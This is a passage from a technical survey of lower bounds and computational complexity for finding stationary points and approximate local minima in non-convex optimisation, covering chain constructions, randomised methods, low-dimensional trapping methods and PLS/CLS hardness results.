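A method may use all the gradients it has already queried to choose the next point, and computation between queries is not counted. A lower bound of T means that for every method there is a function with the given ℓ, ρ and Δ on which the method needs at least T queries to reach an ε-stationary point. The dimension of that function may grow as ε shrinks.

No such dimension-free theory exists for finding a point where f is close to its global minimum. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, recall that getting within ε of that minimum takes at least about (1/ε)^(d/p) queries in the worst case when the first p derivatives are Lipschitz. For d = 100, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰ queries.

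### One new coordinate per query

The constructions go back to a quadratic that Nesterov called the "worst function in the world":

f(x) = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½Σᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)².

Its minimum is at (1, 1, …, 1). At the origin, only the first partial derivative is non-zero, and each later one stays zero as long as its own coordinate and both neighbours are zero. With η = ¼, gradient descent from the origin visits (0.25, 0, 0, …), then (0.375, 0.0625, 0, …), then (0.453, 0.125, 0.016, 0, …), so each query makes one more coordinate non-zero. No zero-respecting method can go faster, because it leaves a coordinate at zero until a gradient is non-zero there. Accelerated gradient descent and conjugate gradients are zero-respecting when they start at the origin.

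To prove that these methods need more than T queries, it is enough to find a function of T coordinates with the same chain structure. The function must satisfy the limits on ℓ, ρ and Δ, and its gradient norm must exceed ε wherever the last coordinate is zero.

A method that is not zero-respecting could guess the point (1, 1, …, 1). To cover all deterministic methods, Carmon and colleagues replace the coordinate axes with unknown perpendicular directions. An adversary answers the queries and fixes these directions one at a time, choosing each new one perpendicular to every point queried so far, so guessing does not help. A deterministic method always responds to the same answers in the same way, so the adversary can work through the whole exchange in advance and write down one fixed function. This construction takes about 2T dimensions, T for the chain and T for the queries.

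Nesterov's quadratic also gives a lower bound for convex functions. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the quadratic's first term a weight of 1/T, which lowers the starting value. If the coordinates fall gradually from 1 to 0 and the last one is zero, the gradient can still be as small as order T^(−3/2). After rescaling, the lower bound is ¼√(ℓΔ)/ε queries, which accelerated methods match up to a logarithm. With ℓ = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, convex functions need on the order of 10⁴ queries, compared with 10⁷ or more for the non-convex functions below.

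### When a query returns every derivative

A method that can use Hessians minimises Nesterov's quadratic in one Newton step. In their first paper, Carmon and colleagues therefore use a chain in which higher derivatives do not let a method skip ahead. Its terms have the form −Ψ(xᵢ₋₁)Φ(xᵢ), with mirror images for negative coordinates. Ψ is zero up to ½ and positive beyond it, and Φ increases everywhere. While xᵢ₋₁ and all later coordinates are near zero, f does not depend on xᵢ or any later coordinate, so derivatives of every order contain no information about the rest of the chain.

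The gradient norm of this function exceeds 1 wherever any coordinate is below 1 in absolute value, and the total decrease available is at most 12 per coordinate. Now stretch all lengths by a factor s and multiply all values by a. Up to constants, the gradient has size a/s, the Hessian a/s² and the third derivatives a/s³. Setting a/s = ε leaves one choice:

- If f only has to be ℓ-smooth, a/s² = ℓ gives a = ε²/ℓ. The chain can then have about Δ/a = ℓΔ/ε² coordinates.
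- If f has to be ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz, a/s³ = ρ gives a = √(ε³/ρ), and the chain can have about √ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2) coordinates.

Both numbers are lower bounds for methods that receive all derivatives at every query. Gradient descent is therefore optimal for functions known only to be ℓ-smooth. The Hessian of such a function can change so abruptly that its value at one point gives no useful information about other points. Cubic regularisation is optimal for functions with a Lipschitz Hessian.

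These bounds also hold for randomised methods. An adversary cannot foresee random choices, so Carmon and colleagues draw the chain's directions at random instead. In high dimension, a query of bounded length almost certainly has a component below ½ along every direction the method has not yet found, and Ψ is zero there. This argument could fail for very long queries, so the construction first maps all of space smoothly into a ball and adds a quadratic that keeps the gradient large far from the origin. The proof needs on the order of T² log T dimensions.

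### Gradient methods and the exponent 12/7

Gradient methods use less information than cubic regularisation, so they might need more than ε^(−3/2) queries. To prove it, a chain must reveal one coordinate per gradient but more per Hessian, as Nesterov's quadratic does. In their second paper, Carmon and colleagues add a non-convex term for each coordinate:

½√μ(x₁ − 1)² + ½Σᵢ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + μΣᵢΥ(xᵢ), with Υ′(x) = 120x²(x − 1)/(1 + x²).

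The slope of Υ is zero at 0 and 1 and below −1 between 0.1 and 0.9. This penalises the gradual descent from 1 to 0 that makes the gradient of the quadratic small. Suppose the coordinates take m places to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The quadratic part forces a gradient of order (m + 1/√μ)^(−3/2), which is large for short transitions. The non-convex part contributes about μ at each of the m places, giving a norm of about μ√m, which is large for long transitions. The two are equal near m = 1/√μ, and the gradient norm is at least ¼μ^(3/4) until the method reaches the end of the chain.

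Rescaling as before, with μ chosen to satisfy the limit on ρ, gives a lower bound of order

Δ·ℓ^(3/7)·ρ^(2/7)·ε^(−12/7)

for deterministic methods. This separates gradient methods from cubic regularisation, but falls short of the accelerated rate by a factor of ε^(−1/28), about 1.4 at ε = 10⁻⁴. The practical difference is negligible, but it left open whether a faster method existed. Carmon and colleagues also proved that no chain of this general form, with one non-convex term per coordinate and a penalty on the difference between neighbours, could give a better exponent. They expected that closing the gap would take either a new kind of construction or a substantially different method.

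### Blocks in place of coordinates

In June 2026, Zhou supplied the construction, which replaces each coordinate of the chain with a block of M coordinates. A quadratic links neighbours inside the block. The first coordinate of a block is its entry, and a weighted sum over the second half is its readout. The readout determines the force on the next block's entry. The non-convex function Υ now acts on the readout, so it appears once per block.

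A zero-respecting method cannot move the entry of a block until the previous block's readout is non-zero. It then advances one coordinate per query, so it needs about M/2 queries to reach the block's readout. With N blocks, the gradient stays above ε for about NM/2 queries.

Two limits fix M and N. The quadratic in each block has a lowest curvature γ and a highest curvature of order ℓ, and a signal fades exponentially beyond about √(ℓ/γ) coordinates, so M can be no larger than that order. Only the Υ terms make the Hessian vary. Because each readout spreads over many coordinates, the Hessian varies slowly enough when γ is of order √(ρε). Each block then uses up about ε²/γ = √(ε³/ρ) of the available decrease, so N is of order √ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2). Multiplying the number of blocks by the queries per block gives

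(√ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2)) · (√ℓ/(ρε)^(1/4)) = √ℓ·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4).

This bound depends on ε, ℓ, ρ and Δ in the same way as the query count of Li and Lin's restarted method. The two factors correspond to the number of rounds in the accelerated methods and the number of steps in each round. Ignoring constants, ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴ give about a million stages of ten queries each.

When ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1, the theorem's explicit conditions require ε to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The result therefore establishes how the number of queries grows but does not predict that number at any realistic accuracy.

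Zhou first considered the problem in 2019 but made little progress. In May 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the earlier literature and asked it to search for a lower-bound construction. After several rounds it identified the block chain. He then checked and simplified the proofs with its help.

The same construction shows how much extra smoothness helps deterministic methods that use values and gradients. If the third derivatives are also Lipschitz, the best exponent is 5/3, which the 2017 method of Carmon and colleagues reaches up to a logarithmic factor. Lipschitz derivatives of order four and above do not lower it further. By contrast, methods that can query the first p derivatives attain the exponent (p + 1)/p, which approaches 1 as p grows.

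### Randomised methods

The adversary in the deterministic proof must know what the method will do next, so the block chain alone does not rule out a faster randomised method. Hiding the whole function behind flat regions, as in the chain for all derivatives, cannot work either, because the resulting bound would also apply to cubic regularisation, which needs only ε^(−3/2) queries. The quadratic part must therefore stay visible, and in 2017 no one had a suitable lower bound for randomised gradient methods on quadratics.

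Two independent papers from October 2026 overcame this. Zhang and colleagues proved the ε^(−7/4) bound for any randomised method that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every function. An automated research system powered by GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of their work. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) obtained the same exponent in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*. The first author, Huanjian Zhou, is not the Zhou associated with the block chain.

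Both papers use a sequence of linear systems Aₛzₛ = bₛ, one per block. Leaving out some technical terms, the function is

Σₛ ½zₛᵀAₛzₛ − b₁ᵀz₁ − Σₛ Gₛ₋₁(zₛ₋₁)·bₛᵀzₛ,

where the last sum starts at s = 2. The gate Gₛ₋₁ is a smooth function that is zero until the method has nearly solved the previous system. In the version of Zhou and colleagues, it is 1 within a distance 2r of that system's solution and 0 beyond 3r, where r is of order √(ε/ρ). A method therefore has to solve about ε^(−3/2) systems in order. Each has a condition number of about ℓ/√(ρε) and takes about the square root of that many queries.

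The gates act on the linear terms because those terms are small. Switching on curvature of size ℓ over a distance r would change the Hessian at a rate of ℓ/r, which exceeds ρ whenever ε < ℓ²/ρ. Switching on a linear term with coefficient of size ε over the same distance changes the Hessian at a rate of only about ε/r² = ρ.

The matrices Aₛ are accessible from the start, so a method could study all of them in parallel while it works on the first system. Zhang and colleagues block this shortcut by giving each matrix only a few distinct eigenvalues, each shared by a very large set of perpendicular directions. Earlier queries explore only a small part of each set, and the vector bₛ points in a fresh random direction within it, so learning about the matrix before bₛ is known does not help much.

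An open gate's gradient may also reveal information about the hidden directions. The proof accounts for this by comparing the real queries with an easier version of the problem that reveals each bₛ at a fixed time and all of Aₛ some queries later. Even with this extra information, a method cannot finish early. Finally, the proof shows that a method cannot succeed by stopping partway, because at every ε-stationary point all the gates are open and the final system is nearly solved.

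For smoother functions, the lower bounds do not always match the best known methods. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound with exponent 3/2 + 1/(2p) for randomised methods when the gradient and the p-th derivative are Lipschitz. For p = 3 this exponent is 5/3, which matches the known method up to a logarithm, but for p = 4 it is 13/8, slightly below the best known rate. If the gradient need not be Lipschitz, their lower bound has exponent 5/3 for every p ≥ 3. The methods that reach 5/3 also use function values. For methods that use only gradients, the best exponent for p = 3 is between 5/3 and 7/4.

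### From small gradients to approximate local minima

Every approximate local minimum is also an ε-stationary point, so all the bounds above also apply to this stricter target. On the hard functions, the gradient norm stays above ε at every point a method visits until the end, so the delay comes entirely from searching for a small gradient, not from saddles.

For methods that use full Hessians, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant, because cubic regularisation finds approximate local minima at the lower bound's rate. For gradient methods, the exponent 7/4 is also optimal for finding approximate local minima, but the known upper bounds include a logarithmic factor, in some cases to the sixth power, that is absent from the lower bounds.

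### What randomness changes

Randomness does not improve the ε^(−7/4) rate for small gradients in high dimension, but it makes a large difference at a saddle or maximum. Carmon and colleagues illustrate this with a bowl turned downwards along one hidden direction r, a unit vector:

f(x) = −(r·x)², with gradient −2(r·x)r.

An adversary can answer every query of a deterministic method with value zero and gradient zero, as long as some direction is perpendicular to all the points queried so far. In d dimensions, such a direction exists for at least d − 1 queries. At each of those points the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2, so none of them is an approximate local minimum for small ε.

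This f has no lower bound, so Δ is infinite. We can use cos(r·x) instead, which has ℓ = ρ = 1 and Δ at most 2. Its value is 1 and its gradient is zero at every point perpendicular to r, so any deterministic gradient method needs at least on the order of d queries in the worst case. On the order of d queries is also enough to examine one point, because differencing gradients along the d axes recovers the whole Hessian.

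A randomized method solves the problem with one query, because a random point x satisfies r·x ≠ 0 with probability one and the gradient there is a multiple of r. For a million variables, that is one query, compared with 999,999 without randomness. Accelerated methods therefore need randomness to reach approximate local minima at a nearly dimension-free rate.

One random query is enough here only because f is flat in all other directions. If f also curves in those directions, the method has to amplify the component along the direction of lowest curvature, as perturbed gradient descent does, and the number of queries grows like log d.

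According to Carmon and colleagues, a 2017 result of Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht on approximating eigenvectors implies that every randomised gradient method that escapes saddles needs at least on the order of log d queries. Guarantees for finding approximate local minima therefore cannot be fully dimension-free, even though such guarantees exist for ε-stationary points. This supports Li and Lin's conjecture that some logarithmic factor must appear.

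The number of gradient queries the known methods need grows as ε^(−7/4) times a logarithm of d, because they may have to search for negative curvature many times. The two lower bounds, ε^(−7/4) and log d, do not imply that this product is necessary, because a method that needed only their sum would be consistent with both.

### Fewer queries in low dimension

The lower bounds need many dimensions because a chain with one direction per query cannot fit in a low-dimensional space. Zhou and colleagues state that the deterministic block chain needs a dimension of order ε^(−7/4), while their own randomised bound needs one of order ε⁻⁵. At ε = 10⁻⁴, these are about 10⁷ and 10²⁰, ignoring constants. It is not known whether a smaller dimension would be enough for the randomised bound.

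Below these dimensions, methods whose bounds depend explicitly on d can need fewer queries. The table below compares four of these methods with the best dimension-free rate under the same smoothness assumptions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Queries | Smoothness | Better than | When d is below | Limit at ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Newton | d^(1/4)·ε^(−13/8) | Lipschitz Hessian | ε^(−7/4) | ε^(−1/2) | 100 |
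| Gradient steps with estimated Hessians | d + d^(1/3)·ε^(−3/2) | Lipschitz Hessian | ε^(−7/4) | ε^(−3/4) | 1,000 |
| Cutting planes | d·ε^(−4/3) | Lipschitz third derivatives | ε^(−5/3) | ε^(−1/3) | 21 |
| Trapping or descent | d² + d^(4/3)·ε^(−4/3) | Lipschitz third derivatives | ε^(−5/3) | ε^(−1/4) | 10 |

In one or two dimensions, trapping methods do better still. Suppose x lies inside a bounded region and every boundary point y satisfies

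f(y) > f(x) − ε‖y − x‖.

The region then contains an ε-stationary point, namely any minimiser of f(y) + ε‖y − x‖ over the region. This function equals f(x) at y = x and is larger on the boundary, so its minimisers are in the interior. There the gradient of f has norm at most ε, because it balances the slope of the added term, which is at most ε. A trapping method checks that the function exceeds f(x) on the boundary, shrinks the region and repeats.

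In the plane, the boundary is a curve, and about 1/ε function values are enough in total, which is optimal for methods that use only function values. In d dimensions, trapping takes about ε^(−(d−1)) function values, so it is slower than gradient descent once there are four variables.

Randomness and function values matter much more in one dimension than in high dimension. For ℓ-smooth functions in one dimension, Chewi, Bubeck and Salim showed in 2023 that deterministic methods using only gradients need order ε⁻² queries, while randomised ones need order ε⁻¹. If function values are also available, order log(1/ε) queries are enough for a deterministic method. They conjectured that the advantage of randomised gradient-only methods disappears in two dimensions.

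Zhou and colleagues disproved this with a trapping method that recovers differences in f by integrating gradients along lines. In two dimensions, it takes about ε^(−4/3) queries for ℓ-smooth functions and about ε^(−6/5) if the Hessian is Lipschitz. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the Lipschitz-Hessian rate gives about 63,000 queries, compared with 10⁷ for the dimension-free rate.

Trapping can be combined with descent to make it useful with more variables. If some boundary point fails the test by a clear margin, f is lower there, and the method moves to that point. Otherwise the region contains an approximate stationary point. Each move lowers f by a guaranteed amount, so the exponent of ε no longer grows with d. All these low-dimensional methods guarantee only a small gradient, so the point they return may still be a saddle.

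## What complexity theory says about avoiding saddles

The query bounds treat f as a black box and ignore the computation between queries. In complexity theory, the algorithm receives a program that computes f and its derivatives, and its running time includes every operation. An efficient algorithm must run in time polynomial in the length of its input, including the digits of ε. No known algorithm for finding approximate local minima is efficient by this standard, even in two dimensions, and there is good evidence that no efficient one exists.

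### Search problems that always have a solution

A smooth function that is bounded below always has approximate local minima, so the only difficulty is finding one. Such problems belong to the class TFNP, which contains search problems where every input has a solution and a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A TFNP problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Complexity theorists therefore classify TFNP problems by the reason a solution must exist.

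In the class PLS (polynomial local search), a solution exists because values from a finite set cannot improve forever. The defining problem has 2ⁿ points and two short programs, N and P. N maps each point v to a proposed neighbour N(v), and P assigns each point a value. The task is to find a point whose proposed neighbour is no better, so that P(N(v)) ≥ P(v).

For example, suppose we want to split the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that moving any single vertex does not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. Take a triangle with edge weights ab = 3, bc = 2 and ac = 1, and start with all three vertices in one group. Moving a to the other group raises the total from 0 to 4, and then moving c raises it to 5. No single move can now increase the total, so the search stops.

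With whole-number weights, each move adds at least 1, so the search takes at most as many moves as the sum of the weights. But a weight with 50 digits can be close to 10⁵⁰, so this bound can be exponential in the length of the input. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete, meaning that it belongs to PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in PLS. A problem is PLS-hard if every problem in PLS reduces to it, whether or not it belongs to PLS.

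The class CLS (continuous local search) replaces the finite set with a cube and the two programs with continuous functions p and g. The task is to find a point x where p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε. In one dimension, let p(x) = (x − 0.3)² on [0, 1], and let g move x halfway to 0.3. Each step lowers p by ¾(x − 0.3)², so the solutions are the points within √(4ε/3) of 0.3.

A CLS problem has a solution for two reasons. The value p cannot fall forever, and g, a continuous map of the cube to itself, has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Finding approximate fixed points of such maps is complete for the class PPAD. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proved that CLS contains exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. CLS is therefore part of PLS, and researchers believe it is smaller.

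### Small gradients with and without a boundary

On a bounded region, projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and, if that step leaves the region, moves to the nearest point in it. It stops at a KKT point, where either the gradient is zero or the boundary blocks every direction in which f initially falls. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding an approximate KKT point is CLS-complete, even on the unit square. The problem is in CLS because f can serve as p and the projected gradient step as g, and both are continuous.

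Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* that finding an ε-stationary point without constraints is PLS-complete in two or more dimensions. Removing the constraints therefore makes the problem harder, unless PLS = CLS.

The difference arises because Brouwer's theorem requires a bounded region. On the whole line, arctan x is smooth and bounded but has a positive slope everywhere, so every gradient step moves the point. Restricting the search to a large box would not help, because new KKT points could appear on its boundary. To show that the problem belongs to PLS, Hollender and Zampetakis instead use a large grid and keep only the points whose distance from the origin and function value are consistent with descent from the origin.

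Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* that finding an approximate local minimum is also PLS-complete in the unconstrained case. The problem belongs to PLS because gradient steps and negative curvature steps on a fine grid both lower f, so f can serve as P. It is PLS-hard because even finding a point with a small gradient remains PLS-hard when f has a Lipschitz Hessian and the algorithm receives a program that computes it.

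### Saddles inside a square

On a bounded region, points with small gradients are easier to find, so adding the curvature condition could make the problem harder. In November 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that it does, unless PLS = CLS, by showing that finding an approximate local minimum is PLS-hard on the unit square, even when f, its gradient and its Hessian all have Lipschitz constant 1.

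The result holds even when every approximate KKT point lies at least 1/12 away from the boundary. In that case, no constraint is active at a solution, and the usual definition of an approximate local minimum applies. Finding an approximate KKT point on the same square is only CLS-complete, so the added difficulty must come from avoiding strict saddles and maxima.

The proof starts from another PLS-complete problem, Iter. Its input is a short program C that maps each integer from 1 to 2ⁿ to an integer in the same range, with C(1) > 1. A solution is an integer x for which either C(x) < x, or C(x) > x and C(C(x)) = C(x). For example, if C(1) = 2, C(2) = 3, C(3) = 4 and C(4) = 4, then 3 is a solution. Applying C repeatedly from 1 finds a solution, but it can take close to 2ⁿ steps.

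Kontogiannis and colleagues turn C into a landscape on a grid with N = 6·2ⁿ + 6 cells per side:

- Each number k that C does not leave fixed has a vertical column, and f falls as you move up it.
- If k is not a solution, a corridor at the top leads downhill to the column of C(k).
- If k is a solution, the column ends at a place where an approximate local minimum can occur.
- Elsewhere, descent leads away from the boundary and through a return corridor to the bottom of the columns.

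The grid is exponentially large, but a program can evaluate f quickly at any point because it needs only the data at the four corners of the cell containing that point. Within each cell, f is a polynomial of degree five in each variable, which keeps the second derivatives continuous across cells.

Where corridors and columns cross, the prescribed descent directions conflict and unwanted stationary points can appear. Earlier constructions ruled these points out. Doing so on a square is impossible unless PLS = CLS, because every approximate KKT point would then give a solution to Iter. Kontogiannis and colleagues allow the unwanted points but give them negative curvature. In every cell away from a solution, any point with gradient norm at most 10⁻¹⁰ has a Hessian eigenvalue below −10⁻¹⁰.

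### Counting digits instead of accuracy

This hardness result is consistent with the polynomial bounds for perturbed gradient descent and related methods, because those bounds are polynomial in 1/ε, not in the number of digits needed to write ε. Changing ε from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds only 50 digits to the input but raises ε⁻² from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰. Similarly, local search in the graph example is fast when the weights are small but can take exponentially long when they have many digits.

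After rescaling to the unit square, the hard functions require

ε = 10⁻²⁰/(2¹⁵²N⁴).

For n = 100, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰. The number of digits grows only in proportion to n, while the descent path can pass through about 2ⁿ columns. Fearnley and colleagues also need an exponentially small ε, and they point out that this is unavoidable because gradient descent would otherwise solve the problem in polynomial time. The theorems therefore do not rule out fast algorithms at an accuracy such as 10⁻⁴ when the smoothness constants are moderate. If ε stays fixed, the hard functions need smoothness constants that grow exponentially with n.

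In one dimension, time polynomial in the number of digits is achievable. Kontogiannis and colleagues place a fine grid on an interval and compare the value at the middle grid point with the values at its two neighbours. If neither neighbour is lower, the search stops. Otherwise it continues in the half that contains a lower neighbour. At an interior grid point x with no lower neighbour, Taylor's theorem gives

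|f′(x)| ≤ ½ℓh and f″(x) ≥ −⅓ρh,

where h is the grid spacing. On an interval of length 1 with ℓ = ρ = 1, an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes at most about 330 halvings. A point in the plane does not divide the region into two halves, so this method does not extend to two dimensions.

### Why a continuous rule can stand still at a maximum

The 2026 result also limits the kinds of update rule that can avoid saddles. Kontogiannis and colleagues first tried to prove that the problem belongs to CLS by making an existing saddle-avoiding method continuous. The double well

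φ(x) = (x² − 1)² on [−2, 2]

shows why this is difficult. Its minima are at −1 and 1, and it has a local maximum at 0, where φ″(0) = −4.

Suppose an update rule moves x to x + d(x), where the step d(x) never points uphill and is non-zero at every point near 0, except possibly 0 itself. Because φ increases just to the left of 0 and decreases just to the right, d(x) must be negative on the left and positive on the right. If d is continuous, then d(0) = 0, so the rule leaves x unchanged at the maximum.

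Gradient descent behaves this way. Its step is d(x) = 4ηx(1 − x²), which is zero at x = 0.

Other methods escape because they are not continuous rules of this kind. With a random kick, the current point no longer determines the next one. A deterministic method can always step to the right at 0, but it is then discontinuous, because its step jumps from negative to positive as x reaches 0.

A continuous rule can avoid getting stuck at the maximum if it can move uphill. Repeatedly moving x to (x + 1)/2 always leads to the minimum at 1, but the first step from the minimum at −1 goes to 0 and raises φ from 0 to 1. To design such a rule for a general function, we would need to know the location of an approximate local minimum in advance.

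In two dimensions, even choosing a direction of negative curvature continuously can be impossible. For x³/6 − xy²/2, the Hessian has eigenvalues −1 and 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Following the eigenvector for −1 continuously once round the circle from the point (−1, 0) turns it from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the opposite direction along the same line.

These examples give the intuition but do not prove a general barrier, since a single function may have a suitable continuous rule. The theorem concerns a rule that has to work for every function in the class, at every accuracy ε, and that meets three conditions:

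- The next point is a Lipschitz function of the current point, with a constant that a program can compute in polynomial time.
- A program can compute the next point in time polynomial in the number of digits in the input.
- For some fixed c > 0, every point that the rule moves by less than cε is an approximate local minimum.

Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that no such rule exists unless PLS is contained in CLS, even if all approximate KKT points lie well inside the square. Such a rule would map the square continuously to itself, so finding a point that it barely moves would be in PPAD. If every such point were an approximate local minimum, finding approximate local minima would also be in PPAD. Since that problem is PLS-hard, all of PLS would be in PPAD, and therefore in CLS.

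The theorem constrains the points that an update rule barely moves, but it does not constrain the path from a typical starting point. On the double well, gradient descent with a small step size reaches a minimum from every start except 0. The barrier is therefore consistent with Lee and colleagues' theorem that a random start almost never leads to a strict saddle.

### When constraints make solutions hard to check

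If x lies on the boundary, a direction of negative curvature may lead out of the allowed region, so the curvature condition needs a new definition. Researchers use two definitions, and both also require x to be an approximate KKT point. The active-constraint definition applies the curvature condition only to directions that keep x on every constraint boundary it already touches. The feasible-direction definition applies it to every allowed displacement of length at most 1 along which f does not initially rise.

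*SNAP* (Lu, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2019) compares such definitions on f(x) = −x₁² − x₂² over the unit square. The global maximum is at the corner (0, 0), where two constraint boundaries meet. No direction stays on both boundaries, so the corner automatically meets the active-constraint definition. It fails the feasible-direction definition because f curves downwards towards the interior.

An eigenvalue computation is enough to check the active-constraint definition. Checking the other is coNP-hard when the dimension can grow. Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, prove this with a graph problem. Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph with n vertices, J the matrix of all ones, and

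Q = (t − ½)(I + A) − J.

Consider the function ½dᵀQd over vectors d with no negative entries, and test the origin. If the graph has a set of t vertices with no edges between them, let d be 1/√t at those vertices and zero elsewhere. Then dᵀ(I + A)d = 1 and dᵀJd = t, so dᵀQd = −½, and the origin fails the test for any curvature tolerance below ½. If the graph has no such set, dᵀQd is never negative, so the origin passes. Testing the origin therefore decides whether such a set exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

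The value −½ does not shrink as the graph grows, so allowing time polynomial in 1/ε does not remove this difficulty, unlike the PLS-hardness.

*HOUDINI* (2022) notes that earlier guarantees either use only active constraints or assume a subroutine that solves NP-hard problems. An exhaustive search over the constraints is feasible when there are only a few.

The table gives the classification for two or more dimensions.

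| Task | No constraints | Bounded polytope, fixed dimension | Bounded polytope, growing dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient or KKT point | PLS-complete | CLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| Approximate local minimum, active-constraint definition | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| Approximate local minimum, feasible-direction definition | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | coNP-hard to check |

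With the active-constraint definition, the problem is PLS-hard in growing dimension even for quadratic functions. Kontogiannis and colleagues show this with the graph-splitting problem. Each vertex i gets a coordinate xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the values 0 and 1 stand for the two groups. They extend the total weight C(x) between the groups to the whole cube and minimise

(−2C(x) + Σxᵢ(1 − xᵢ))/S,

where S is a scaling constant. The second derivative along each coordinate is −2/S, so only corners of the cube can qualify. At a corner, moving vertex i to the other group changes the total weight by some whole number Δᵢ, and the slope of the function in that direction is (1 − 2Δᵢ)/S. This is negative exactly when the move improves the split, so the solutions are the splits that no single move can improve.

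Lu and colleagues show that the two definitions usually agree for exact solutions, because adding a small random linear term to f makes them equivalent with probability one. In their example, adding 0.001(x₁ + x₂) makes the corner (0, 0) a true local minimum. But the corner is still a poor solution, because the perturbed function falls below its value there once x₁ exceeds 0.001. They leave open the harder question of whether the approximate versions also agree.

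The SNAP method uses the active-constraint definition and alternates projected gradient steps with negative curvature steps. A curvature step either lowers f by a guaranteed amount or reaches a new constraint boundary. A version that uses only gradients needs on the order of ε^(−5/2) iterations, and the work per iteration is polynomial in the dimension and the number of constraints.

Plain projected gradient descent has no such guarantee under the feasible-direction definition, even from a random start. Nouiehed and colleagues give an example with one constraint:

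f(x, y) = −xy·exp(−x² − y²) + ½y², with x + y ≤ 0.

The origin is a strict saddle, and f curves downwards along the allowed direction (−1, −1). But for any constant step size below 2/3, projected gradient descent converges to the origin from every point in a small square next to (0.5, −0.5). Gradient steps from there leave the allowed region, and the projection maps the resulting points onto the line x + y = 0. The iterates then move along this line towards the origin.

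The proof of Lee and colleagues fails here because projection can map a region of positive area onto a line, so the starting points that lead to a saddle need not form a null set. Nouiehed and colleagues conjecture that random perturbations do not solve the problem in general. At this saddle, however, a small displacement towards (−1, −1) lets gradient descent escape.
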